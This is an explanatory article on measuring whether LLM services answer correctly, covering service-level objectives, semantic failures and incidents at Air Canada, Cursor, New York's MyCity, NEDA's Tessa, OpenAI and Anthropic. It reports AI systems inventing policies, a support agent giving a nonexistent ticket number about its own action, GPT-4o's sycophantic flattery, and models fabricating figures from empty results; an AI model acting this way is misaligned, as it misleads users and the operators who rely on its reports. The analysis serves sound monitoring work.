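# Measuring whether an AI service behaves correctly, beyond uptime and latency

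## What do uptime and latency measure, and what do they leave out?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model of text that writes a reply to the text it receives. Companies and public bodies now use LLMs to deal with people, for example in a shop's chat window, on a bank's phone line, or in an assistant that tells employees how much leave they have left. An LLM service is the whole product, including the model, the instructions that steer it, the documents it can search, the filters on its output and any tools it can use, such as a lookup in an order database. The operator is the organisation that offers the service to users and decides how it should behave. The operator often rents the model from another company, the model provider.

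Operators usually watch whether a service is up and how fast it responds. Both habits come from site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping large computer systems running, which many engineers learned from Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*. A service can do well on both measures and still tell a customer something false. To catch that, an operator needs a behavioural metric, a measure of what the service says or does.

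### Indicators, objectives, agreements and budgets

The standard vocabulary comes from Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the book's first edition. A service level indicator (SLI) is a measured quantity that describes the service, such as the time a request takes or the share of requests that fail. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends writing it as a ratio:

SLI = good events ÷ total events

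A service level objective (SLO) is the target an operator sets for an indicator over a stated period, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. A service level agreement (SLA) is a contractual promise about service levels, with a remedy if the operator breaks it. Google distinguishes the two by asking what happens when the service misses the target. If no one owes a rebate or penalty, the target is almost certainly an SLO.

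The error budget is what remains when one subtracts the objective from 100%. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so an availability objective of 99.9% leaves 0.1% of that, or about 43 minutes of downtime, the same figure that Google's *Availability Table* gives for a month. Google itself mostly counts requests instead of minutes, because a service spread across the world is nearly always up somewhere. On that reckoning a service with 3 million requests in four weeks may fail 3,000 of them, and a single outage that fails 1,500 uses up half the budget. The number has consequences. Under the practice that Google's *Embracing Risk* describes, developers may go on releasing new versions while some budget remains, and when they have spent it, releases can stop until the system is more resilient. (One could try the same arithmetic on wrong answers, though there it runs into trouble that downtime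 never causes.)

An uptime figure depends on which replies count as successes. Web services usually judge this by the HTTP status code, a three-digit number that the server attaches to each reply: 200 for success, numbers in the 400s when the request was at fault, and numbers in the 500s when the server was. Google's worked example, for a mobile game, counts every reply as a success unless its code is in the 500s. Engineers have applied the same rule to language models. *Dashboards & Dragons* (Griffith and Furino, 2025), a talk about the AI platform at the financial data company Bloomberg, gives a sample objective that more than 99.9% of calls to an LLM service return something other than a 500-type code. A second sample objective is that the first piece of the reply arrives within 500 milliseconds for 99.9% of traffic. Neither objective measures whether the model's output is correct, although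 another slide lists correctness among the key issues with such models.

### One question on its way through the service

Suppose a furniture shop's customer asks whether it is too late to return a sofa that arrived 40 days ago and is still in its packaging. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, but until last year it accepted them for 60.

The shop's software first builds a prompt from the customer's question and the operator's standing instructions, such as to be polite and rely only on the shop's documents. It then looks for relevant documents. Usually it converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, searches a database for passages with similar numbers, re-orders the results by relevance and copies the best few into the prompt. After receiving the prompt, the model may answer immediately or first request a tool, in this case a lookup of the customer's order.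 The shop's software runs the lookup and returns the result to the model. Once the model has written its answer, an output filter checks it for forbidden content and either blocks it or sends it to the customer.

Now let the search turn up last year's returns policy, which nobody removed from the database. With invented but ordinary timings, the log might look like this:

| Step | Status | Time | What happened |
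|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | 200 | 90 ms | Found the old policy, with its 60-day limit |
| Model, first call | 200 | 600 ms | Requested the order record |
| Order lookup | 200 | 140 ms | Returned the right order, delivered 40 days ago |
| Model, second call | 200 | 1,300 ms | Wrote that the customer has 20 days left |
| Output filter | 200 | 70 ms | Found nothing forbidden |
| Whole request | 200 | 2,250 ms | The customer received a wrong answer |

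A conventional monitor stores the second and third columns. The customer cares about the last column, and no status code or response time contains any of that information. The status-code rule counted this request as a good event, so it used none of the budget for failed requests. The request was too slow for the 500-millisecond objective, but a correct answer that took the same route would have been just as slow. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) observes that error rates, latency percentiles and availability probes all measure whether there is a response, not its quality.

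Status codes can be unreliable even as a record of delivery. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of companies that host language models for others, reports success codes attached to replies whose body was an error message. The faults an operator can detect also depend on where the monitor is placed. A monitor after the output filter receives only what the filter let through, while one at the model receives the raw drafts, so the same fault can be visible at one point and hidden at the other. Gaikwad (2026) therefore forbids comparing results from different observation points in *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection*, an unfinished draft submitted to the internet's main standards body.

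### Why a success code used to be good enough

For much conventional software, the status code was a reasonable stand-in for correctness. For example, when a bank builds a web page that shows a customer's balance, a programmer writes the rule for finding the balance and colleagues test it before release. The program then does the same thing with the same input every time. Day-to-day problems are mostly breakages, such as a database that stops accepting connections, and these tend to produce a 500 error. So the bank can check the logic before release and use monitoring to detect breakages.

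Reliability engineers knew this was a convenience. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* counts a success code "coupled with the wrong content" as an error, and says that only end-to-end tests of the whole system can detect it. Google's chapter on service level objectives says that correctness matters for every system, but that it often depends on the data rather than the infrastructure and so is "usually not an SRE responsibility to meet." For data such as a bank balance, someone else usually had that responsibility.

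Some ordinary systems return a success code with incorrect content. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program requests data from another. One of them, which searches for people by job and employer, returned the success code 200 for all of the following searches. A search for the seniority level "vp" at companies within a certain range of sizes returned 28,417 people. The same search with "vice_president" in place of "vp" returned none. With a hyphen in the size range where the vendor expected a comma, the search returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size range, because the server had ignored the condition.

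The team then sent 219 slightly malformed requests to 27 vendors. All 111 bad values produced a proper error when the vendor had declared the parameter's permitted values in machine-readable form, but 44 of 61 failed without an error when the vendor had only described the permitted values in a sentence for human readers. The researchers have ties to Monid, the company whose platform carried the requests, and they tested only vendors on that platform. Still, the difference is large enough that it probably isn't limited to those vendors.

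Cloud engineers call a related problem gray failure. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a mismatch in which at least one user finds a system unhealthy while the system's own monitor rates it healthy. In one incident at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, a faulty driver cut virtual machines off from the network. The monitoring program didn't detect the fault because the machines' regular "still alive" signals reached it by a local route that avoided the broken part, so no repair began until a customer complained. Seven years later, Li and Huang (2024), in *Gray Failure*, were still presenting cases from Azure.

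The gap between responding and responding correctly existed before language models, but these models widen it in more than one way.

The furniture shop can learn much less from testing before release than the bank, which could check its rule once. The shop has no such rule to check, only a great many possible answers. Customers can type anything, and the same question may get a different answer tomorrow. In the talk *Observability for LLMs*, Munaf (2026), a reliability engineer at TikTok, lists other sources of unpredictability, including small changes in the prompt, variation in what the search retrieves, and a provider's changes to the model.

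A language model can also confidently give a false answer when an API it uses fails silently. When Li and colleagues let language models work with the misbehaving APIs, the models detected the silent failure in 12% of cases, and in 41% they stated that something did not exist when it did. The researchers picked tasks where the silent failure was present, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. Still, the models mostly accepted results that would probably make a programmer suspicious, such as zero vice presidents at all companies of a given size.

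Bad replies can also come from faults outside the model. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a bug in which two processes handled the same conversation at once and each saved its own copy of the history, so the later copy overwrote the earlier one. Parts of the conversation vanished and the replies got worse, but every request returned a 200, the HTTP code for success. Pandey and Singh, who work for a company in this field, found the bug only because they happened to be running a separate test of how well the model kept up its persona. Their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, so it can't show how common such bugs are.

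The last difference, which seems to me the deepest, is whether the user notices the failure. In a gray failure, a customer whose machine has lost its network knows at once. Huang and colleagues don't count it as a failure when neither the user nor the monitor detects a problem. For an LLM service, that may be the worst case on the list. The customer who reads that there are 20 days left to return the sofa doesn't discover the error until the shop refuses the return, and the monitor records only 200s.

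### Semantic failure

A semantic failure is a response that the service delivers successfully but whose content is wrong, forbidden or unsuitable. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies the term to output that is well formed but "unsupported, stale, contradictory, or incorrect." That definition leaves out true answers that the service should not have given, which operators also have to worry about.

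The sofa answer is a case of inaccuracy. It was false, even though it was polite, dealt with a matter the shop wants its assistant to handle, and followed the instruction to rely on the shop's documents.

Suppose the shop sells on instalments, and its written rules require every answer about them to include a fixed warning about missed payments. The service explains the plan correctly but leaves out the warning. Every statement in the answer is true, and the customer may well be pleased with it, but it fails on policy compliance, which means that an answer or action obeys the written rules that bind the service.

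A customer complains that the courier gouged a wall, and the service explains how to sue the courier and how much to claim. The explanation may be sound, and it breaks no written rule, because the rulebook was written with furniture in mind and doesn't mention lawsuits. It is still unauthorised advice, which means advice or a commitment outside what the service is permitted to give, whether or not it is true. This category also includes answers that are unsuitable for the person receiving them, such as a correct reply to a widow cancelling her husband's order that ends with a promotion for recliners.

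These kinds of failure can overlap. If the rulebook had banned legal advice, the answer about the courier would have broken policy too. A false statement about refunds can also be a commitment, as in the case where a tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake about bereavement fares. The distinctions are still useful because each failure needs a different fix. Somebody has to delete the old returns policy, and change the instructions or the filter to address the missing warning. For the lawsuit, the operator must first decide what its assistant is for.

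Faults also differ in how well a monitor detects them. Gaikwad separates policy violations from losses of groundedness, the degree to which the documents given to the service support the claims in its answer, and notes that a monitor may detect one class of fault quickly and miss another entirely. A grounded answer can still be wrong. In the sofa example, a document fully supported the answer, but the document was out of date. The draft also sensibly puts refusals in their own class. A service that declined every question would never say anything false or forbidden, but it would be useless, so an operator has to count needless refusals too.

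### Two kinds of health

Reliability engineers have been slow to take responsibility for monitoring model quality. A speaker at a 2022 USENIX conference for the profession complained that continuous monitoring did not usually cover the quality of machine-learning models, and said that engineers dislike being responsible for metrics they cannot control. By 2026, the vocabulary at least had changed. Munaf distinguishes operational health (latency, errors, availability and throughput) from semantic health (grounding, quality, safety and usefulness), and points out that a 200 OK status does not mean the answer is good.

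Operational problems can also make answers worse. Munaf's slides describe an incident in which error rates stayed normal and latency got only slightly worse while complaints rose. Memory on the graphics processors was running short, so fewer documents fitted into each prompt and more replies broke off before the end. An engineer who knew where to look could have found the cause in the operational data, but those data could not show that the answers had become worse. It is a little surprising, then, that the slides list a rise in the time to the first piece of a reply among the things to investigate quickly, but a falling quality score among the things to watch for drift.

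## What has happened when a working service gave wrong answers?

In the incident that Munaf described, complaints rose while the error rate stayed normal. Complaints also exposed the best-known public failures, and they came from outsiders: a bereaved traveller, some programmers, reporters from two newsrooms, and a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years. This is partly a selection effect, since an operator that catches its own chatbot's mistake has little reason to announce it. One of these four public cases ended in a published legal decision, and the others are known from news reports. None of these accounts includes the operator's monitoring data, so one can only infer what the dashboards showed.

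### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because a close relative has died. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes part of the reply from a screenshot. According to the chatbot, customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

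In fact Air Canada did not accept bereavement claims after the trip. The chatbot's reply linked the words "bereavement fares" to a page titled "Bereavement travel", which stated this rule. Moffatt relied on the reply and booked two one-way flights at full price, C$794.98 out and C$845.38 back. Moffatt also telephoned the airline that day, and an employee quoted a bereavement fare of about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether it could be claimed after the trip, so the call did not correct the mistake either.

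Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November 2022 and sent the airline the screenshot on 5 February 2023. Three days later, 89 days after the false answer, an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Nothing in the decision suggests that Air Canada knew of the error any earlier, and it is unknown how many other travellers received the same answer.

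The airline still refused to pay, so Moffatt went to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. To succeed in a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and this reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

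The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. This is a better argument, because the chatbot's reply linked to it. Rivers rejected it because the airline had not explained why customers should trust the page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. Finally, Air Canada relied on its contract terms, but it never gave the tribunal a copy.

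The ruling on the link also matters for measurement. Many operators have their assistants cite a source with each answer, and they can easily count how many answers carry a citation. The answer Moffatt received would have passed that test because it included a link. To find the error, an operator would have had to compare the answer with the linked page.

On 14 February 2024 Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest in interest and fees. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but did not specify what care would have been enough. Air Canada had not told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. It may not have been a language model, since the conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many company chatbots still picked from scripted replies.

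After the decision, Ars Technica reported in *Air Canada must honor refund policy invented by airline's chatbot* that the airline appeared to have withdrawn the chatbot. In October 2026, three lawyers at a South African firm described the British Columbia case as instructive, though it does not bind South African courts (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026, *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*).

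### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025, Cursor, an AI programming assistant made by Anysphere, began logging some customers out when they moved from one computer to another. One of them wrote to customer support. According to eWeek, "Sam" replied by email that Cursor was meant to work with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was a bot, and the policy was a hallucination, the usual term for a statement that a language model makes up and presents as fact.

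The customer posted about the exchange on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Other users then reported cancelling their subscriptions, as Goldman wrote in *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025). The company posted a correction on Reddit three hours later, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Another AI bot causes a mess after inventing a company policy* (2025). Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised and confirmed that customers could use Cursor on several machines. The company refunded the customer and began labelling AI-written support emails.

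Three hours is quick, but that is measured only from the public complaint. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes a report from The Register, refers to more than one customer who had received such a reply. There is no public record of when the first of those emails was sent.

According to the same report, the logouts came from a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of several operations finishes first. On slow connections it created unwanted sessions. The customers who wrote to support were reporting a real fault, but the bot told them that everything was working as intended. Because companies often learn about bugs from support messages, the bot may also have delayed the repair if it gave this answer to many people, although no published account establishes that.

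Anysphere still uses automated support. Fortune's *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (2025) reports that an AI help desk now handles 80% of the company's own employees' support tickets. That figure measures the system's workload but not its accuracy. Its wrong answers are also less likely to become public, because employees are less likely than customers to post them on Reddit.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

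New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city advertised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages." On 29 March 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, published the results of their own tests. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the chatbot answered yes when asked whether a business could take a share of its workers' tips, whether it could refuse cash, and whether a landlord could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two practices are illegal in New York, and the third is illegal except in rare circumstances.

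The service had been open to the public for about five months by then. At a panel discussion that March, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had praised its availability and speed, saying it "can service people 24/7 without being put on hold". Kim also mentioned the Air Canada case and added, "That can't happen to government."

The city left the chatbot on its official website, as Offenhartz reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses* (2024). Mayor Eric Adams promised that staff would fix the problems. The page already had a warning about incorrect content, and the city added a more prominent one against using the responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup's reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered that they could.

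The reporters also found that the service's answer to a question could change, which is a problem for anyone testing such a service. A tenants' lawyer had asked whether New Yorkers may withhold rent when a landlord fails to make repairs, and had received a flat no. The reporters asked the same question twice, word for word, and both answers differed sharply from the one the lawyer got. They suspected that the city was changing the system at the time. Whatever the reason, testing each question only once would have been a poor guide to what the next visitor would read.

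The city later improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Narrowing the range can prevent errors but also cause needless refusals, and no figures on either are public. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", put its cost at around half a million dollars, and listed it among possible savings. A member of his transition team had come across the newsrooms' reporting. The chatbot was gone by 4 February, 22 months after the first article.

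Neither of The Markup's two later articles names a business that broke the law because of the chatbot. That is weak evidence that none did, because a shopkeeper who believed the answer about tips would have had no reason to complain.

### NEDA's chatbot Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, ran a helpline for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people used it in the year before it closed, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. In the spring of 2023, NEDA decided to close the helpline and promoted a chatbot called Tessa as a resource. In late May, the consultant Sharon Maxwell asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa's first reply included resources for "healthy eating habits". It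 also reports that when Maxwell asked further questions, Tessa advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories.

Similar numbers might appear in an ordinary weight-loss leaflet, and Maxwell accepted that they could sound benign to most people. But for someone with an eating disorder, a focus on weight loss can make the illness worse. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said that such content was against the charity's policy. A check of the facts alone might well have passed these answers, because the problem was that they were unsuitable for their audience.

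On 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, the charity announced that it had taken Tessa down "until further notice". Morris (2023) reports in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* that NEDA had announced its plan to replace the helpline staff less than a week earlier. NEDA continued to offer a screening tool and a map of resources.

The researchers who built Tessa had written all its replies in advance. In 2022 Cass, the company that operated the chatbot, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to compose new replies. Michiel Rauws, who runs Cass, told reporters that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson replied that Cass had never informed NEDA, which would not have approved it. The public record does not show who is right. If Thompson is, the charity was recommending a chatbot without knowing that it now generated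 some of its replies.

There had been earlier warnings. In October 2022 the director of another eating-disorder charity complained that Tessa had urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws attributed it to the prewritten script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the original team, denied that her team wrote it. Rauws also recalled that a generated answer had broken NEDA's guidelines in early 2023. Cass fixed that answer too. The dieting advice followed within months, which suggests that correcting individual replies had not fixed the cause.

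Tessa's creators had used a more systematic method. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that seven of them read the chatbot's conversations at least once a month from December 2019 to May 2020. They covered 52,129 messages from users and about 105,000 from the chatbot in at most 60 hours. That is under a second and a half per message, so they must have skimmed much of the text, and they had no written standard for what counted as a bad reply. They still found serious problems. When one user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The team had made many changes by 10 March 2020, and in the 26,305 lines that users wrote from then on, about half of their total, it found several errors, all minor.

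That exchange seems to suggest that Tessa was rule-based. Chan and colleagues describe the reply as a standard one that went out whatever the user had written, and they corrected it using an algorithm that classified the mood of a user's message. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* cites the same exchange as evidence that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it also contained that algorithm. A fixed script can be unsuitable too, but people can read all of it before release. It is not known whether anyone kept up the monthly reading once Cass had added generated answers.

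### Cases from 2026

Newer incidents have received less coverage. In July 2026 CX Foundation (2026), a trade publication on customer service, reported that the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap had taken its AI support agent offline after it gave a customer false information. The company had found and fixed the cause but was still deciding what part AI should play in its support. The same article describes an April case in which Facebook's AI support agent gave a customer a ticket number that did not exist. A made-up ticket number is worse than an ordinary factual error because it leaves the customer believing that someone is working on the problem.

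In February someone wrote on a British legal-advice forum that a shop's chat assistant had created an 80% discount and the customer had then placed an order for more than £8,000. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal article, uses the story to discuss when a business must honour what its chatbot offers. The story rests on an anonymous post, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

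### The cases side by side

In the four main cases, a screenshot, an email or a reporter's notes prove that the service delivered the answer, so those requests would almost certainly have counted as successes under the status-code rule. What the rest of the dashboard showed is a guess, and so is whether a given measure would have caught the error, which makes the second and fourth columns inference.

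| Case | What availability and latency would have shown | Kind of semantic failure | Measure that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | A normal reply with a working link | Inaccuracy, and a commitment the airline had not approved | Comparing answers with the pages they link to |
| Cursor | A support email sent as usual | Inaccuracy: an invented rule | Groundedness: looking for a company document that contains the rule |
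| MyCity | A service open day and night, with no queue | Inaccuracy, and later advice outside the service's stated scope | Legal questions with answers checked by experts, each asked several times |
| Tessa | Normal replies | Breach of policy, and advice unsuitable for the audience | Reviewing conversations against NEDA's guidelines, especially after a change by the vendor |
| Facebook | A normal reply | Inaccuracy about the service's own action | Looking up each ticket number in the ticket system |
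| British shop (anonymous post) | A normal reply, followed by a large order | Unauthorised commitment | Checking each discount against the list of valid offers |

Air Canada's answer may have had the same cause as the furniture shop's. If someone had written the 90-day rule into the chatbot's script, only comparing the answer with the current policy page would have shown that it was wrong.

Most of the operators reacted quickly once someone showed them the wrong answers. Air Canada admitted the error three days after it received the screenshot, NEDA acted in less than a day, and Cursor's correction took three hours. Most of the known delay came earlier, when nobody who could stop the wrong answers was reading them. Better measurement could have shortened that delay, but it would have helped less in New York, where the city had a list of wrong answers from the newspapers and still kept the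 chatbot running for almost two more years.

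## Why do conventional monitors miss these failures, and how often?

A conventional monitor raises an alarm when requests fail or slow down, so it can detect a wrong answer only if whatever made the answer wrong also caused an error or a delay. Often that doesn't happen, for several reasons, and an incident may involve more than one.

### How the error gets lost

The plainest reason is the status-code rule, which popular monitoring tools such as Prometheus and Datadog follow, as Pandey and Singh point out. One bug in their catalogue shows what can go wrong even when a service returns a success code. Some applications let a model request two tools at once, for example to open two files. The model's output arrives in small pieces, each numbered to show which request it belongs to. LiteLLM, a widely used program that relays requests to many model providers, numbered every piece 0, so the application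 combined the two requests into a garbled string and saved it in the conversation history. An error appeared only on the next turn, when the application sent the history back, and it looked like a network problem.

Sometimes a failing component produces no error because engineers have designed the system to keep running when a part of it breaks. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Mukund Pandey, 2026) describes one such case. A user-profile service began to time out occasionally, and the system filled the gaps with old or default values. These had the right format but lacked important fields. The eligibility rules treated them as complete, and wrong approvals rose for one group of requests. The logs recorded no failures. The same could happen at the furniture shop if its stock system timed out and the assistant received last night's list, which would still include a sofa sold this morning.

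A latency target can even cause the fault. In another of Pandey's examples, a decision system had to reply within 100 to 150 milliseconds. When heavy load slowed its lookups, it met the limit by skipping them and switching to a simpler model, which left it without information it needed. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes a similar problem with cost cutting. When operators reduce costs by shortening prompts, falling back to weaker models or reusing stored answers, accuracy can drop without any alert.

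Language models can also hide a failure by turning an error message into a believable answer. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a case from a personal assistant that Wu runs, which collects notes and sends its owner regular digests. One night a malformed character in some scraped text cut a request short, and the server rejected it with a 400 error. A logging function wrote its messages into the same stream as the program's data, so the error text ended up in the material for the digest. A language model then looked for themes in that material and wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models), which the system delivered as a routine digest. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". The most important repair was a single redirection that kept log messages out of the data.

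The models that Li and colleagues tested on misbehaving APIs did something similar with empty results. In the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, no retry found a search term that worked, and in 12% of them the models made up a figure, such as "5 to 7 million engineers" at US companies. Most answers included some hedge, which is better than a flat falsehood, but the user still has to judge the answer while knowing less about the search than the model does.

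An error is even harder to detect when the API returns plausible data. A car-sales API in the same study described its condition filter as "used or new", although the filter also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" all 23 times. The API returned 21 ordinary used cars, with no error and no suspicious gap. Only someone who compared the results with the original request could have noticed the mistake.

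### When the provider changes something

A service that runs on a rented model can also start behaving differently when nobody on the operator's staff has touched it. *Evaluation Blindness*, by the independent researcher Priyanka Bajaj, gives an example from March 2023, when developers noticed that GPT-4 followed instructions differently and wrote code in another style, although OpenAI had announced no update. Bajaj says the change went undetected for 168 hours, which is probably an estimate because it is exactly a week.

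Providers themselves can miss such changes. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began withdrawing the update, which took about a day.

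The postmortem does not mention latency or error rates, and there is no obvious reason why flattery would affect either. But OpenAI was checking far more than uptime. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with other users'. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers'.

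That reaction was a poor guide, because a model that has learned to please people will tend to do well in a test of whether they are pleased. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made some of its Claude models' answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. It also describes a wrong setting on one type of chip, which corrupted some output, and a fault in a compiler, the software that translates the model's code for the chip, which affected the smaller Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. In its public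 incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic dates the first bug from 5 August to 4 September and thanks users for the detailed reports that helped to find the bugs.

The percentage of requests affected by a fault can understate how many people it reaches. An unofficial summary, *a postmortem of three recent issues*, reports that about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. After that, a user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so the fault would have affected some users much more that month than the average suggests.

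Anthropic was running evaluations throughout, but the company admits in its postmortem that these "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. Any operator that wants to check live answers will face the same conflict between privacy and monitoring, because a person or a program has to read them.

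Anthropic had another such episode in the spring of 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes, two of which the company had made to reduce latency. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. The change would have looked like an improvement on a latency chart, but users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

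The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Finding the cause took more than a week. The third change was an instruction that, among other things, limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm in it. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

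These companies know more about their models than almost any operator does. They already measured behaviour as well as uptime, but their tests missed the behaviour that had changed. An operator can make the same mistake by adding a general quality score and assuming it covers everything.

### How often it happens

Nobody knows what share of wrong answers conventional monitoring misses, because measuring it would require counting all the wrong answers. The available studies count incidents instead.

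Bajaj's paper has the broadest collection. Its central term, evaluation blindness, describes a system that is failing while every measure its operator has reads normal. The blindness is incidental if the available data could have revealed the failure but nobody had set up the check, and structural if no available signal could have revealed it. The sofa answer is incidental because the shop had the current returns policy and could have compared the answer with it.

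The collection has 50 incidents. Fourteen are composites that Bajaj constructed from anonymised patterns in companies, and the paper leaves them out of its main figure. The other 36 come from public sources such as court documents, regulators' filings, company postmortems and the press. Bajaj classes 19 of the 36, or 53%, as silent, meaning that no alert went off and someone discovered the failure through a complaint, an audit or a manual review. The paper gives percentages for each class of failure, which work out as follows:

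| Class of failure | Public incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 |
| Integration, such as out-of-date documents | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation, where the tests themselves mislead | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure, such as outages and delays | 4 | 0 |
| Model drift, such as an unannounced update | 4 | 2 |

The evaluation and infrastructure rows could distort the total, because evaluation failures are silent by Bajaj's definition and ordinary monitors are designed to catch infrastructure failures. Without these two rows, the figure is 14 out of 27, or 52%, so the main finding does not depend on either.

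Even a random sample of 36 cases would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and this sample is far from random. A fault that an alert caught within five minutes rarely reaches a court or a newspaper, which probably inflates the share of silent failures. The sample also omits failures that nobody has discovered, which lowers that share. Some of the cases have nothing to do with language models, such as one about a Waymo self-driving car and another about Horizon, the British Post Office accounting system that dates from 1999 and led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches.

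Bajaj also labelled the incidents alone. Mukund Pandey, whose paper Bajaj cites as support, checked 20 of them and agreed on every one. But Pandey received only the definitions of the classes, so the agreement covers the class of each failure, not whether it was silent. The paper also contains a careless inconsistency. Its abstract describes operational failures, such as missing procedures, as the wholly silent class, while its body says this of evaluation failures and includes no public example of an operational failure. The 53% is best read as about half of one person's collection.

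Pandey proposes seven ways in which automated decision systems fail in use, and simulates a case where accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of a system's output collapsed. Bajaj wrongly cites this simulation as empirical data. Pandey generated five weekly batches of 100 outputs, cut the number of categories from 20 to 3, and deliberately held the accuracy steady. The diversity score is the number of different categories divided by the number of outputs, so it had to fall from 0.20 to 0.03. A second score, which Pandey recommends as an early warning, went back up in the fourth week although only 8 categories were left.

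The simulation illustrates a failure that could happen in practice. If an assistant began answering every question about delivery with the same safe paragraph, a reviewer who graded the answers one by one might pass them all. Pandey reports that the output of a real recommendation system narrowed in this way for one to two weeks before anyone noticed, but gives no data from it.

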